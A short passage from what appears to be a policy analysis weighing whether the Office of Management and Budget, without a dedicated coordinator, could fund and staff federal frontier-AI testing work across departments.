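The simplest alternative is to rely on OMB and have no coordinator with budget powers. OMB can change an apportionment within days, approve shifts of money in all three departments at once and include the $80 million in the president's next request. It needs no new law to do this, and no secretary can refuse it without going to the president. In the first month of the April case, relying on an OMB director who cared about the problem would work better than any design except the response fund.

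OMB's director oversees the entire federal budget and has sought cuts at both CISA and NIST. Few of OMB's examiners could judge whether a biological test of an AI model was worth $5 million or $15 million. OMB could fix much of this by assigning all of frontier AI to three or four examiners and borrowing a tester from CAISI to advise them. It could do so this winter, in time for the spring guidance on the fiscal 2029 budget, but a later director could dissolve the team just as quickly.
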